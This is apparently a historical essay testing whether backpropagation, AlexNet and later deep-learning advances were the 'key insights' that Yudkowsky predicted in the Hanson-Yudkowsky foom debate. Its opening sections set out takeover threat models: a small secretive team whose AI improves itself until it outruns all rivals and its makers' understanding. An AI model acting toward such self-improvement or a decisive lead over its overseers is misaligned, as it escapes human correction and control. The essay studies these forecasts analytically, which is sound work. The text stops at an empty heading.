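# Were deep learning's advances the key insights that classical AI-risk writers expected?

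## What classical AI-risk writers meant by key insights

Artificial general intelligence, or general AI, means a machine that can do most kinds of intellectual work a person can do and can learn new kinds. A chess program does not qualify because it can only play chess. Some of the first people to write about the dangers of general AI, above all Eliezer Yudkowsky, expected a small team to build it after finding a few deep ideas about how thinking works. They thought computing power mattered much less. We call this view the insight model.

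Today's strongest AI systems came out of deep learning, the practice of building and training large neural networks. Accounts of the field's progress often cite four advances: backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each part of a network should change; AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network; residual networks, a 2015 design that made very deep networks trainable; and the transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models. People still disagree about whether these were the insights Yudkowsky was waiting for. To judge that, we need to define a few terms and then state fairly exactly what he expected.

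A neural network is a program made of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes a result to the next layer. The weights determine what the network does, and no programmer writes them. They start out random, and training then adjusts them. A computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

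Compute is the amount of calculation that training takes. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Scale is a looser term that covers the size of the network, the amount of training data and the compute together. A network's architecture is which parts it has and how they connect. Two networks of equal size can get very different results from the same data if their architectures differ, so a new architecture is a natural candidate for a key insight. Classical AI-risk writers used "architecture" more broadly, for the overall design of any mind, including a brain.

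### A brain in a box in a basement

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) records this older argument in a series of blog posts from late 2008, the transcript of a live debate in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street, and a long technical report that Yudkowsky finished in 2013. Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They disagreed mainly about "foom", a scenario in which an AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve its own program, each improvement makes the next one easier, and within weeks or hours the AI is far ahead of everyone else. Key insights entered the debate as an explanation of how a small project could be the first to build an AI capable of starting this process.

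At Jane Street, Yudkowsky described what he and his colleagues had in mind with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement." A programming team much like the small, hopeful AI projects of the time finds some new deep insights, combines them with other scientists' published work, and, working in a basement, eventually builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Near the end of the debate, he described the alternative he rejected, in which a large existing industry gradually reaches some level of quality. He expected somebody's working prototype to drive events. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review that rates Hanson the somewhat better forecaster, cites a 2006 website on which Yudkowsky's institute sought money to create a self-improving AI of its own.

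On this view, a small team would be enough because the hardware already existed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had forecast the speed of 2008's supercomputers and judged that they would match a human brain. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the speed forecast was about right, but he thought Moravec had overestimated the computing power a mind needs. He suspected that a mind of roughly human ability could run on an ordinary desktop computer of 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996, because evolution had designed the brain poorly and neurons are very slow. A neuron fires about a hundred times a second, so the brain can take only about a hundred successive steps in that time, whereas a 2008 processor ran through two billion cycles. He thought the brain's parallelism, with billions of cells active at once, was mostly a way of making up for that slowness.

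This number is the most quoted in the debate, but it deserves less weight than it usually gets. It appeared in a comment under a blog post about manufacturing, and Yudkowsky ended the comment by calling it an eyeball estimate with "no real numbers behind it." His underlying belief was firmer. In a full post the same week, he wrote that computing hardware had advanced far ahead of AI theory, so people owned extremely fast machines they did not know how to use for thinking. He thought more hardware would not help a bad design, and said he would not fear Cyc, a database of hand-entered common-sense facts, even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon.

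By 2013 Yudkowsky had turned this into a rough ranking of ways to use computing power. Adding minds helps least, making minds larger or faster helps more, and improving their design helps most. He argued that in areas of computer science with visible progress, and certainly in computer chess, today's program on a ten-year-old computer usually does better than a ten-year-old program on today's computer.

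He also relied heavily on an argument from biology. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has almost the same areas, since the two lineages split only about five million years ago, yet only humans have science. Yudkowsky inferred that most of the difference comes from better algorithms, and that a modest change in design can therefore produce an enormous gain in ability. He admitted that this inference rests on a single case. In 2008 he claimed only that the record "lightly suggests" such a threshold, and he allowed that the gap might be the sum of many changes, with no final missing piece.

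### Hanson's opposing prediction

Hanson argued from the example of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in the early 1960s that computers could help people build better computer tools, which would help them build better ones still. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals in San Francisco. If insight into a powerful, self-reinforcing technology were enough to pull ahead of the world, Engelbart's team should have done so. Instead, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because tools need thousands of small insights as well as the few big ones, and the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

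Hanson argued at Jane Street that a brain's power comes mostly from its content, meaning the large stock of knowledge, routines and strategies it holds. He compared minds to New York. Someone could list the flaws in the city's layout and build a better-planned city in the desert, but few people would move there, because a city's value lies in all the particular things that go on in it.

Hanson was not persuaded by the chimpanzee argument. He replied that humans got ahead when language let them pass on what they had learned, so that knowledge could accumulate socially rather than genetically. Culture brings little benefit until it has enough support, and then it brings a great deal, so a large architectural advantage isn't needed to explain humans' success. He attributed chimpanzees' absence from the workforce to temperament, since people have managed to domesticate only a tiny fraction of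 animal species. Yudkowsky pressed him on this explanation, which is not very convincing because taming a chimpanzee would not make it good at physics. Hanson's argument about culture is stronger. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky concedes that the effects of larger populations, writing and better brains are hard to separate, and that any gains credited to population and writing cannot also be credited to better brains. The biological case therefore does not settle how many insights are missing or how large they are.

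A few days after the live debate, Hanson explained in writing why he thought powerful architectural insights were rare. He said that economists who study innovation find that most of its value comes from many small improvements. He had also spent nine years in AI research, and said that older researchers in the field tend to see each new architecture as a rearrangement of old ones. His third reason was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules and that both debaters admired. Its growth petered out, and Lenat concluded that it simply had too little knowledge.

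Hanson's most relevant reason here was the track record of AI itself. He wrote that successes come when hardware gets cheap enough for people to run old methods more vigorously, and that the big recent ones had come from combining many different small contributions. He cited Watson, the IBM system that had won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* that February, and an essay by the AI researcher Peter Norvig on masses of data beating elegant theories. "New architecture deserves only small credit for recent success," he wrote. He expected future superintelligences to owe their abilities mainly to content and computational resources, with general architectural innovations adding only a little.

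Hanson made that definite prediction about what would get the credit in July 2011, more than a year before AlexNet, but he was not predicting deep learning. In 2008, the content he had in mind was the kind that Lenat's staff typed into Cyc by hand, though by 2011 he allowed that Cyc might hold too little of it, or the wrong sort. He also thought that computers would most likely gain human abilities through scanning a brain and simulating it cell by cell. He did not rule out the basement scenario. According to Kaj Sotala's summary of the exchange for the book, Hanson put the probability that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1 percent, while Yudkowsky put it at more than 10 percent.

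Hanson listed "lumpy design" among the conditions that let one competitor beat the rest by a wide margin. The more a product's quality depends on a few crucial choices, the more competitors' results will differ. "Lumpiness" has since become the usual name for the property in dispute, the extent to which progress comes in a few large steps rather than many small ones.

### Six tests

The insight model is several claims at once, and they can come apart. Three people might find a simple idea that every laboratory in the world is using within the year, or a decisive idea might turn out to have forty parents. So it helps to put six separate questions to any advance that someone offers as a key insight:

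1. Few: do a handful of ideas like this one account for most of the progress?
2. Simple: does the idea fit on a page?
3. Small group: did a few people find it?
4. Missing piece: was the idea what the field lacked, rather than hardware or data, and would others have been slow to find it?
5. Lead: did the finders pull ahead because the idea failed to spread?
6. Explanatory: does the idea say how intelligence works, and not only how to train a network?

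Yudkowsky never wrote such a list. He committed to some of these much more firmly than to others, and a fair test has to account for that.

Yudkowsky gave a rough number for "few" at Jane Street. He described reading through *The MIT Encyclopedia of the Cognitive Sciences* and then Judea Pearl's book on probabilistic reasoning, which contains a real insight into the nature of causality, and asking how many more insights of that size the subject needs. He guessed about ten, certainly more than one and fewer than a thousand, and probably fewer than a hundred. He called this one of his more intuitive judgments. When he said "one or two" some minutes later, he was answering a different question. Hanson had claimed that a machine in a basement would need a whole heap of architectural advantages to outrun the world, and Yudkowsky thought one or two might be enough. His guess of ten commits him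 only to an order of magnitude, so it fits a history of deep learning with ten or twenty decisive ideas but not one with several hundred small ones.

Yudkowsky argued from the genome that the brain's design is simple. Human DNA holds about 750 megabytes, and he reckoned at least 90 percent of that to be junk, which leaves at most 75 megabytes for the entire body. The brain's design must fit into part of that, and he thought it less complicated than the Windows operating system of the day. The argument limits how much design a newborn brain can contain, but not how much the brain can go on to learn, which Hanson thought was the source of most of its power. Yudkowsky answered that learning itself looks like one master trick, though he could not quite say what the trick was. The obvious candidate, updating beliefs by the rules of probability, takes far too much calculation in its exact form,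 so any real mind must use an approximation. Elsewhere he described the brain as a set of major systems that cooperate, each with its own job. Pearl's insight, which he gave as an example, took a book to set out. Requiring an insight to fit on a page is therefore stricter than anything he proposed, and an idea that narrowly misses that standard should not count against him.

Yudkowsky held the small-group claim firmly in 2011. When an audience member asked about governments, he replied that AI called for very good researchers whom nobody pestered for progress reports, and was not a problem to throw "warm bodies" or "warm computers" at. Even then, he thought the prototype might draw on many published insights and on other people's code, and at one point he imagined a group with five insights of its own while the rest of the field published another ten. The claim was weaker in the 2013 report,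 whose typical scenario opens with an AI project under "a hedge fund, academia, Google, or a government". One of the routes it lists is that somebody with money applies an unprecedented amount of computing power to algorithms that scale tolerably well.

The first half of "missing piece", that ideas rather than hardware were lacking, is central to the model, and the desktop estimate, the Moon-sized computer and the 2013 ranking all reflect it. The later text qualifies this claim too. Yudkowsky still thought it pointless to forecast AI by extrapolating the growth of computing power. But he wrote that he knew relatively little about the returns to sheer size, that weak hardware can make a method perform too badly to be worth improving, and that he could not rule out an AI that a large agency had run on huge amounts of hardware from the start. He even thought it possible that an existing design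 would take off when somebody added far more computing power, as a nuclear pile goes critical when somebody adds more uranium bricks, though he repeatedly said he expected the opposite.

The second half, that nobody else would soon have found the idea, has almost no support in the texts. In Yudkowsky's most extreme local scenario, the nearest rival is only seven days behind, but the leading AI improves itself so quickly at the end that the rival cannot catch up. An idea that three other teams were about to publish would fit this scenario. The condition still belongs in the test, because without it there is no way to tell what difference the finders made. But an advance that fails only this condition does not count against Yudkowsky's view.

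Yudkowsky thought the lead would come from two sources. The first was secrecy. When an audience member suggested that people have every incentive to release partial results, he answered that his institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish. The second was that AI projects had such different designs that an improvement to one would be of little use to another. Hanson replied that secrets leak through conferences and staff who change jobs, and that the size of a lead depends on how many insights there are. If one team has thirty insights that its rivals lack, the rivals will have thirty of their own, and the net advantage will be small. One team is likely to hold the decisive idea alone for a while only if a single idea decides everything.

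Yudkowsky, though, expected most of the lead to come from self-improvement. He defined the local case by a quantity *k*, modeled on a nuclear chain reaction, which is roughly the number of further improvements each improvement sets off. Progress dies away without continued human effort if *k* is below one, but builds on itself if *k* is above one, and the first project to reach that point wins almost regardless of what projects share with each other. Yudkowsky said in 2013 that this expectation drove his view much more than the incompatibility of designs, a point he had partly conceded to Hanson after seeing how fast chess programs improved once their developers shared code. Human researchers made all four of the deep-learning advances. If such an advance spread to everyone within months, that counts against what he said about secrecy and incompatible designs, but not against his claim about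 machines that improve themselves.

People most often overstate Yudkowsky's position on whether a key insight had to be explanatory. In a December 2008 post, he described three ways AI development could go. In the first, programmers with strong insight into intelligence build a mind that can modify itself with provable safety. He could see no other route to an AI with good aims. In the second, programmers with only partial insight, or no fundamental insight, find tricks that work, and the resulting machine improves itself until it understands intelligence better than they do. He called this the major nightmare scenario. In the third, a machine does many tasks very well but cannot redesign itself. It may already use huge amounts of hardware, and its makers push it smoothly to average human ability. He thought this less likely and said that if it happened, it would count against him to some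 degree.

So he held that safe general AI had to wait for a theory of intelligence, but he never held this about general AI as such. This is why he was impatient at Jane Street with people who were impressed that one can train a neural network to do something without knowing how it does it, as though the ignorance made it work. He said that, all else equal, not understanding your own software is a bad thing.

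## Backpropagation, 1970 to 2011

The hard part of training a network is working out which way to shift a weight deep inside it, because that weight affects the output only through the units after it. Backpropagation finds the right direction for every weight in a single pass. It is the oldest of the four advances, and AlexNet, residual networks and the transformer all depend on it.

### How the method works

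In the forward pass, the computer runs an example through the network from input to output and keeps every number it produces. It then measures the error and works backward from the output, layer by layer, to find how much a slight change in each weight would change the error. Finally, it adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

The backward step uses the chain rule of calculus, which Gottfried Leibniz wrote down in 1676. For example, if turning a dial one notch moves a lever three notches, and each notch of the lever moves a needle two notches, then turning the dial one notch moves the needle six notches.

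The smallest network that shows all this has one input, one output and one hidden unit between them. Suppose the input is 2 and the right answer is 1. The weight from the input to the hidden unit starts at 0.5, and the weight from there to the output starts at 2.

The hidden unit receives 0.5 × 2 = 1 and applies a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1 using the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). The result is 0.731. The output is 2 × 0.731 = 1.462, which is 0.462 too high. A common measure of error is half the square of this gap, because its slope with respect to the output is the gap itself, 0.462.

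Now the computer works backward. If the output weight rises slightly, the output rises 0.731 times as much, so the weight's effect on the error is 0.462 × 0.731 = 0.338. The hidden unit's effect is 0.462 × 2 = 0.924. Multiplying this by the slope of the sigmoid at that point, 0.731 × (1 − 0.731) = 0.197, gives the effect of the hidden unit's total input, 0.182. Multiplying that by the network's input, 2, gives the effect of the first weight, 0.364.

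Both effects are positive, so both weights should fall. With a step size of 0.1, the output weight goes from 2 to 1.966 and the first weight from 0.5 to 0.464. On the next run, the output is 1.409 and the gap shrinks from 0.462 to 0.409.

A slower method would get the same answer by changing one weight slightly, rerunning the network to see how the error changes, and repeating this for every weight. NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce English text, had 18,629 weights, so a single update would have taken 18,629 extra runs. Backpropagation reuses the values it has already computed for later layers. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural-network researcher in Switzerland, notes in *Who invented backpropagation?* that its backward pass takes about as much computation as one forward pass. He therefore objects when people call backpropagation merely the chain rule, because the chain rule can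 also be applied in many inefficient ways.

### Who found it

Neural-network researchers of the early 1960s badly wanted such a method but did not find it. Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early learning machine called the perceptron, wrote about "back-propagating" errors in 1962, but his rules for doing it were guesswork. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff spent years trying to train a network with two layers and gave up. All of them used units that jump from 0 to 1. The slope is zero on both sides of the jump, and a zero in place of the 0.197 above would have eliminated the signal to the first weight.

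Liu's essay *backstory of backpropagation*, which draws on interviews with the pioneers, quotes Widrow as saying that "[we] would have given our eye teeth" for something like backpropagation. Liu is puzzled that they didn't discover it. He thinks the most likely explanation is bad luck, followed by the common belief that real neurons are all-or-nothing devices.

In 1960 Henry Kelley published a precursor of backpropagation in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system such as a rocket. Schmidhuber's *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) credits Seppo Linnainmaa with first publishing the modern method, in 1970. Linnainmaa wanted to know how rounding errors build up in long calculations. He described the method in a Finnish master's thesis that did not mention neural networks, and Liu found almost no citations of it before the 2010s.

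Liu thinks Paul Werbos has the best claim to have originated backpropagation for neural networks. Werbos worked it out at Harvard around 1971 while trying to turn Freud's idea of psychic energy into mathematics. By his own account, his thesis committee first doubted it would work and later told him it was too simple for a Harvard doctorate. He asked Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, for support. Minsky replied that everybody knew a neuron sends either a 1 or a 0, and that nobody would believe two non-biologists who said otherwise. Werbos got his doctorate in 1974 by using the method to fit a political scientist's model of nationalism. He did not manage to publish a proposal to train neural networks this way until 1982.

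At about that time, the psychologist David Rumelhart rediscovered backpropagation in San Diego by extending an old rule for training a single layer. His colleague Geoffrey Hinton told him it would not work, because he thought it would get stuck at settings that no small change could improve, even though much better ones existed. Hinton preferred Boltzmann machines, a type of network he had helped to invent, and spent more than a year trying to make them work well. When he returned to backpropagation, none of his students would program it, so he did it himself over a weekend. He initially concluded from the weights in his first test that the method had failed, but then saw that the error was zero.

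The 1986 *Nature* paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation popular. In a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton said that David Parker and Yann LeCun had each invented it independently in 1985, but Marcus, in *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, relays a colleague's statement that Parker had it in 1982. Hinton dates his own group's discovery to 1981, while Liu dates it to 1982.

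The argument over who deserves credit for backpropagation continued long after the work itself. Schmidhuber complains that several authors who republished the method in the 1980s failed to cite earlier work, even in later surveys. He repeated the charge when Hinton won the Honda Prize in 2019. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) reports Hinton's reply: "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation." Hinton agreed that Rumelhart had come to it long after people in other fields, and that the 1986 authors had missed predecessors because they did not know the history. He claimed credit for clearly demonstrating that the method could learn interesting internal representations, meaning useful features that the hidden units develop without a programmer specifying them. The dispute resumed in 2024, when Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics.

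Schmidhuber has an admitted interest here, since his history gives his own team's work a prominent place. But he and Hinton disagree about credit far more than about the order of events, and the order is what matters for the insight model. Werbos, Rumelhart, Parker and LeCun each reached the method independently within about fifteen years, three of them within about four. Without the *Nature* paper, the field would probably have lost a year or two. It's harder to say how much the paper depended on timing. Schmidhuber estimates that computing became about a thousand times cheaper between 1970 and 1985, so Rumelhart's group could run demonstrations that would have been very expensive when Werbos was a student.

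### The twenty-five years after 1986

Backpropagation had early successes. LeCun's group at Bell Labs trained convolutional networks to read handwritten digits. These networks apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole image, so they need far fewer separate weights. Banks and postal services used such systems to read checks and envelopes, and companies used other networks to detect credit-card fraud. In speech recognition, a few groups built systems from specialized chips and showed that networks could compete with the best methods given enough processing power.

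Most networks with several hidden layers gave disappointing results, though, and by the late 1990s most machine-learning researchers had moved to support vector machines, which learn only one layer of weights on top of fixed features. These were easier to use, gave repeatable results and had a better theory behind them.

The worked example shows one cause of the trouble. The signal fell from 0.924 to 0.182 as it passed back through the hidden unit, because the sigmoid's slope there was 0.197. A sigmoid's slope is never more than 0.25, and each further layer multiplies the signal by another such slope. If all the weights equal 1, a chain of ten sigmoid units multiplies the signal by at most 0.25 to the tenth power, or about one millionth. With weights of 0.5, the limit is about one billionth. The layers nearest the output then learn while the early ones barely change. Sepp Hochreiter described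 this problem, called the vanishing gradient, in 1991.

Larger weights don't reliably fix the problem, because they can push units onto the flat ends of the curve, where the slope is close to zero, or make the signal grow out of control. The figure of a millionth is only a rough guide to real networks, because their layers contain many units and signals add up along many paths.

In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh showed that backpropagation worked on deep networks if the weights started from good values. They found those values by pre-training, in which each layer first learns to represent its input without labels. Schmidhuber says he introduced this kind of pre-training in 1991.

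The other remedy was a different activation function, the curve that a unit applies to its total input. A rectified linear unit outputs zero for any negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged. Its slope is 1 whenever it is active, so ten active units in a row do not shrink the signal. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) describe it as a pleasant surprise that these units made deep networks easy to train without pre-training. Kunihiko Fukushima had used them in a neural network in 1969.

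### Training on graphics cards

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip designed to draw images by doing many simple calculations at once. Training a network consists mostly of such calculations. Several groups tried training networks on GPUs from 2004 onward, but programmers had to write their calculations as drawing operations until 2007, when the chipmaker Nvidia released a general programming language for its cards. In 2009 Rajat Raina and colleagues at Stanford used GPUs for pre-training, and two graduate students used them to train a speech network that slightly beat the best earlier result on a standard test.

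The most informative experiment came from Schmidhuber's laboratory. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) tested whether deep networks failed under plain backpropagation or just needed more training time. They used no pre-training, no convolution and no rectified linear units. Their data came from MNIST, a 1998 collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Before each round of training, they slightly rotated, stretched and warped the training images, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. One graphics card ran the forward and backward passes about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor.

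| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Test error | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 0.49% | 23.4 |
| 3 | 3.26 | 0.46% | 44.2 |
| 4 | 6.69 | 0.41% | 66.7 |
| 5 | 12.11 | 0.35% | 114.5 |
| 9 | 8.86 | 0.44% | 107.7 |

The best network got 35 of the 10,000 test digits wrong, four fewer than the previous record of 39, set by a convolutional network with pre-training. The margin was small, but the plain method, given enough computing, had caught up with two decades of refinements. Error fell as the networks grew, though the table doesn't separate the effects of depth and size. The nine-layer network did worse than the five-layer one, which had more weights.

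Nobody had done this earlier because training would have taken too long. On a 2010 processor, which ran at a fortieth of the speed, the best network would have needed about six months. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that processors of the late 1990s were at least 20 times slower still, so training would have taken more than ten years. They concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms, but added that the future belonged to methods that combine both.

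One idea, warping the training images to create extra ones, did contribute a good deal. Patrice Simard and colleagues had introduced the most effective kind of warping in 2003. Without the extra images, a network with 12 million weights might have memorized its training set.

The group's follow-up, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), reports a more than 50-fold speed-up. The group combined several networks, each trained on differently prepared digits, and beat every earlier published method. That year the laboratory also won contests in reading Chinese handwriting and recognizing traffic signs, this time with convolutional networks on GPUs. Schmidhuber describes the traffic-sign result as the first superhuman performance in an international contest of visual pattern recognition.

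### Hinton's account of what had been missing

Hinton has explained the delay several times. In *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, the slides for a 2012 online course, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues blamed computers thousands of times too slow, labeled datasets hundreds of times too small, and poor starting weights. In the lecture, Hinton added that the weights had typically started too small, so the gradients vanished as they passed back through the layers. In 2017 he, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever wrote a prologue for a reprint of their AlexNet paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. There they mentioned only two shortages, writing that deep networks had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation."

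Other versions give different numbers and causes. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo attribute to Hinton the view that computers were millions of times too slow and datasets thousands of times too small. The slides also list the wrong activation function as a cause, in addition to bad starting weights. In an undated tutorial hosted by the University of Toronto, Hinton had faulted backpropagation itself because it needs labels, is very slow with many hidden layers, and can get stuck at poor settings. The figures for computer speed differ by a factor of a thousand, which suggests that none of these figures is a measurement.

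The hardware explanation is also convenient for someone who spent decades defending backpropagation. The 2010 experiment is better evidence for it, because Cireşan and colleagues kept the old algorithm and handwritten-digit dataset and mainly added computing power.

### Backpropagation against the six tests

Backpropagation easily meets the "simple" criterion. The whole method fits on a page, and Werbos nearly didn't get his doctorate because it was so simple. It also meets the "small group" criterion, since Linnainmaa and Werbos each worked alone and the *Nature* paper had three authors. On "few", the record up to 2011 supports Yudkowsky. Besides backpropagation, the methods that worked used convolution, warped training images, better starting weights and new activation functions, which is well within his guess of about ten ideas. But this counts only the large ideas and leaves out the many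 small adjustments that Hanson had in mind.

Backpropagation did not give Werbos the expected "lead". He had the method for about a decade before other neural-network researchers took it up, and obscurity and obstructive employers kept it almost as private as deliberate secrecy would have. Yet he used it on models of politics and natural gas, and got no closer to general AI than anyone else. Once Rumelhart's group had the method, they shared it freely. Rumelhart showed it to Terrence Sejnowski in 1983, three years before the *Nature* paper, and Sejnowski later used it for NETtalk.

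Backpropagation is not "explanatory" either. It specifies how to change a network's weights, but not what the network will learn or why that should amount to intelligence. Hinton said in the 1990s that he had always found it less satisfying than Boltzmann machines. In 1995 Larry Jackel of Bell Labs bet Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines, that by 2000 people would have a theory of why large networks trained this way worked so well. Jackel was wrong, as was Vapnik, who bet that by 2005 nobody would be using them. Yudkowsky had allowed for tricks that work before anyone understands them, so backpropagation's success without such a theory counts more against his hopes for safe AI than against his forecast.

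Whether backpropagation was a "missing piece" depends on the decade. In the 1960s it was missing, and capable people failed to find it for years while control engineers had most of it. After 1986 anyone could read about it, and the next quarter-century is the strongest evidence in its history against the view that the field was held back by a lack of ideas. Minsky had known of Werbos's idea and dismissed it as trivial and impractical. When asked about it in 1991, he said it typically needed 100,000 repetitions and that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for it.

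Good starting weights and rectified linear units were also ideas that came late, and nobody needed a faster computer to write them down. A defender of the insight model can fairly cite them, and Hinton's own lists partly support this argument. But Cireşan and colleagues set their record without pre-training or rectified linear units. Their activation function was a scaled curve that LeCun and colleagues had described in 1998. Its slope reaches about 1.14 at zero, so it largely avoids the sigmoid's built-in shrinkage.

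Recognizing handwritten digits is an easy task, and the new ideas may have mattered more on harder ones. But slow computers probably delayed the ideas as well as the networks, because a researcher in 1998 who wanted to compare two activation functions on a network of that size would have waited ten years for each run.

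## AlexNet and residual networks, 2012 to 2015

Success at recognizing handwritten digits was little evidence that the same methods would work on ordinary photographs, which vary far more. ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues introduced in 2009, and the yearly contest based on it provided a harder test. AlexNet won the contest in 2012, and a residual network won it in 2015.

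### The ImageNet contest

Li's group set out to cover most English nouns in ImageNet. They took the nouns from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, and collected candidate pictures from several search engines. They then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check that each picture matched its noun. By August 2014, ImageNet held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories.

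The contest began in 2010, with 1,000 of these categories and about 1.2 million training images. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, compare it with an older contest, PASCAL, which had 20 categories and 19,737 images in 2010. Programs usually learned from 15 to 30 examples of each category in Caltech 101, one of the first standard collections, and from roughly a thousand in ImageNet. After the first year, the organizers kept the answers for the test images secret and scored every entry on their own server.

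The usual score is the top-5 error, the share of test images whose official label is not among the program's five guesses. Allowing five guesses makes sense because each image has a single label but may show several things, such as a dog next to a bowl of cherries. Five random guesses would be wrong 99.5 percent of the time. Top-1 error, which is always higher, counts only the program's first choice.

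The best entry in the ImageNet competition had a top-5 error of 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. The 2011 winner, from Xerox, used hand-designed features and learned only a final layer that weighed them. The 2012 runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, used a similar method and scored 26.2 percent. The categories changed slightly between years, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the older approach had apparently stopped improving.

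### How AlexNet worked

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the 2012 ImageNet contest with the network now called AlexNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a network of eight layers, the first five convolutional, with 650,000 units and 60 million weights.

In a convolutional layer, the computer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the filter's weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. For example, if a row of six pixels has brightness 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9 and the filter has two weights, −1 and 1, the results along the row are 0, 0, 9, 0, 0. The filter responds only at the edge between dark and light, and would respond the same way wherever the edge was. The network learns these weights rather than having a person choose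 them, and AlexNet's first layer learned filters for edges at different angles and for blobs of color.

AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels square and three color channels deep, for a total of about 35,000 weights. If every unit in that layer had a separate weight for every input number, the layer would need about 38 billion weights. The later convolutional layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones, so they can respond to combinations of edges. Most of the network's 60 million weights are in the last three layers, where each unit takes input from every unit in the layer before.

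AlexNet used rectified linear units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged. In a test on an easier dataset, a smaller network with these units reached a training error of 25 percent six times faster than the same network with an S-shaped activation function. Krizhevsky and his colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with networks as large as AlexNet if they had used the older kind of unit.

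A network with 60 million weights can overfit, memorizing 1.2 million images without learning anything that carries over to new ones. The team used two main methods to limit overfitting. The first was to train on random 224-by-224-pixel patches of each 256-by-256-pixel image, and on their mirror images, which gave 2,048 versions of every photograph.

The second defense was dropout, which switches off each unit in two of the fully connected layers with a probability of one half at each training step. Each unit therefore has to learn something that is useful in combination with many different sets of other units. At test time, the network runs all the units and halves their outputs to compensate. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed.

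The network did not fit on one Nvidia GTX 580, a consumer graphics card with three gigabytes of memory, so Krizhevsky's team split it across two. Each card held half the filters, and the cards exchanged results only at certain layers. Training ran through the images about 90 times and took five to six days.

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 15.3 percent, against Tokyo's 26.2 percent. It averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which were first trained on the whole of ImageNet, some 15 million images. Averaging five networks trained only on the contest's images gave an error of 16.4 percent, and a single network got 18.2 percent. A single network would therefore still have won by eight points, and the averaging and extra images added about three.

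### What each component added

The team measured several components separately. Most of these measurements are ablations, experiments that remove one component to see how much it contributed.

| Component | Cut in top-1 error (points) | Cut in top-5 error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many filters, on two cards instead of one | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Scaling a unit's output down when similar units are active | 1.4 | 1.2 |
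| Overlapping the regions in which the network keeps only the largest value | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Varying the colors of the training images | over 1 | not given |
| Any one of the middle convolutional layers | about 2 | not given |
| Averaging predictions over ten patches of each test image | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Averaging five networks | 2.6 | 1.8 |

No single entry in the table comes close to explaining one network's eight-point lead over the runner-up. The first three together reduce top-5 error by 2.7 points. If their effects add up, a network without them would have had an error of about 21 percent and still won easily. The rest of the lead must come from the large convolutional network itself and the methods that made it trainable, which the table leaves out. The team gave a training speed for rectified linear units and said only that the network overfitted badly without dropout or without random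 patches.

Krizhevsky and his colleagues ranked the unusual features of AlexNet's architecture by importance, with rectified linear units first and training on two GPUs second. Both matter mainly because they let researchers train a larger network in the same time.

Very little of this was new in 2012. LeCun had already used convolutional networks to read digits, and Schmidhuber's laboratory had run such networks on GPUs. Krizhevsky's team acknowledged that their two-GPU layout resembled one of that laboratory's designs. Altering training images and using rectified linear units were also older ideas. Dropout was the main exception, and Hinton's group had described it only that summer. The network's size was also new. The team claimed it was one of the largest convolutional networks trained up to that time, and they trained it using GPU code that Krizhevsky had heavily optimized.

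Without ImageNet, which was three years old by 2012, a network as large as AlexNet would have had too little data to learn from. But the team found that 1.2 million examples were enough to train networks too big for one GPU, and wrote that the size of their network was limited mainly by GPU memory and by how long they were willing to train it. They expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available."

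### How quickly rivals caught up

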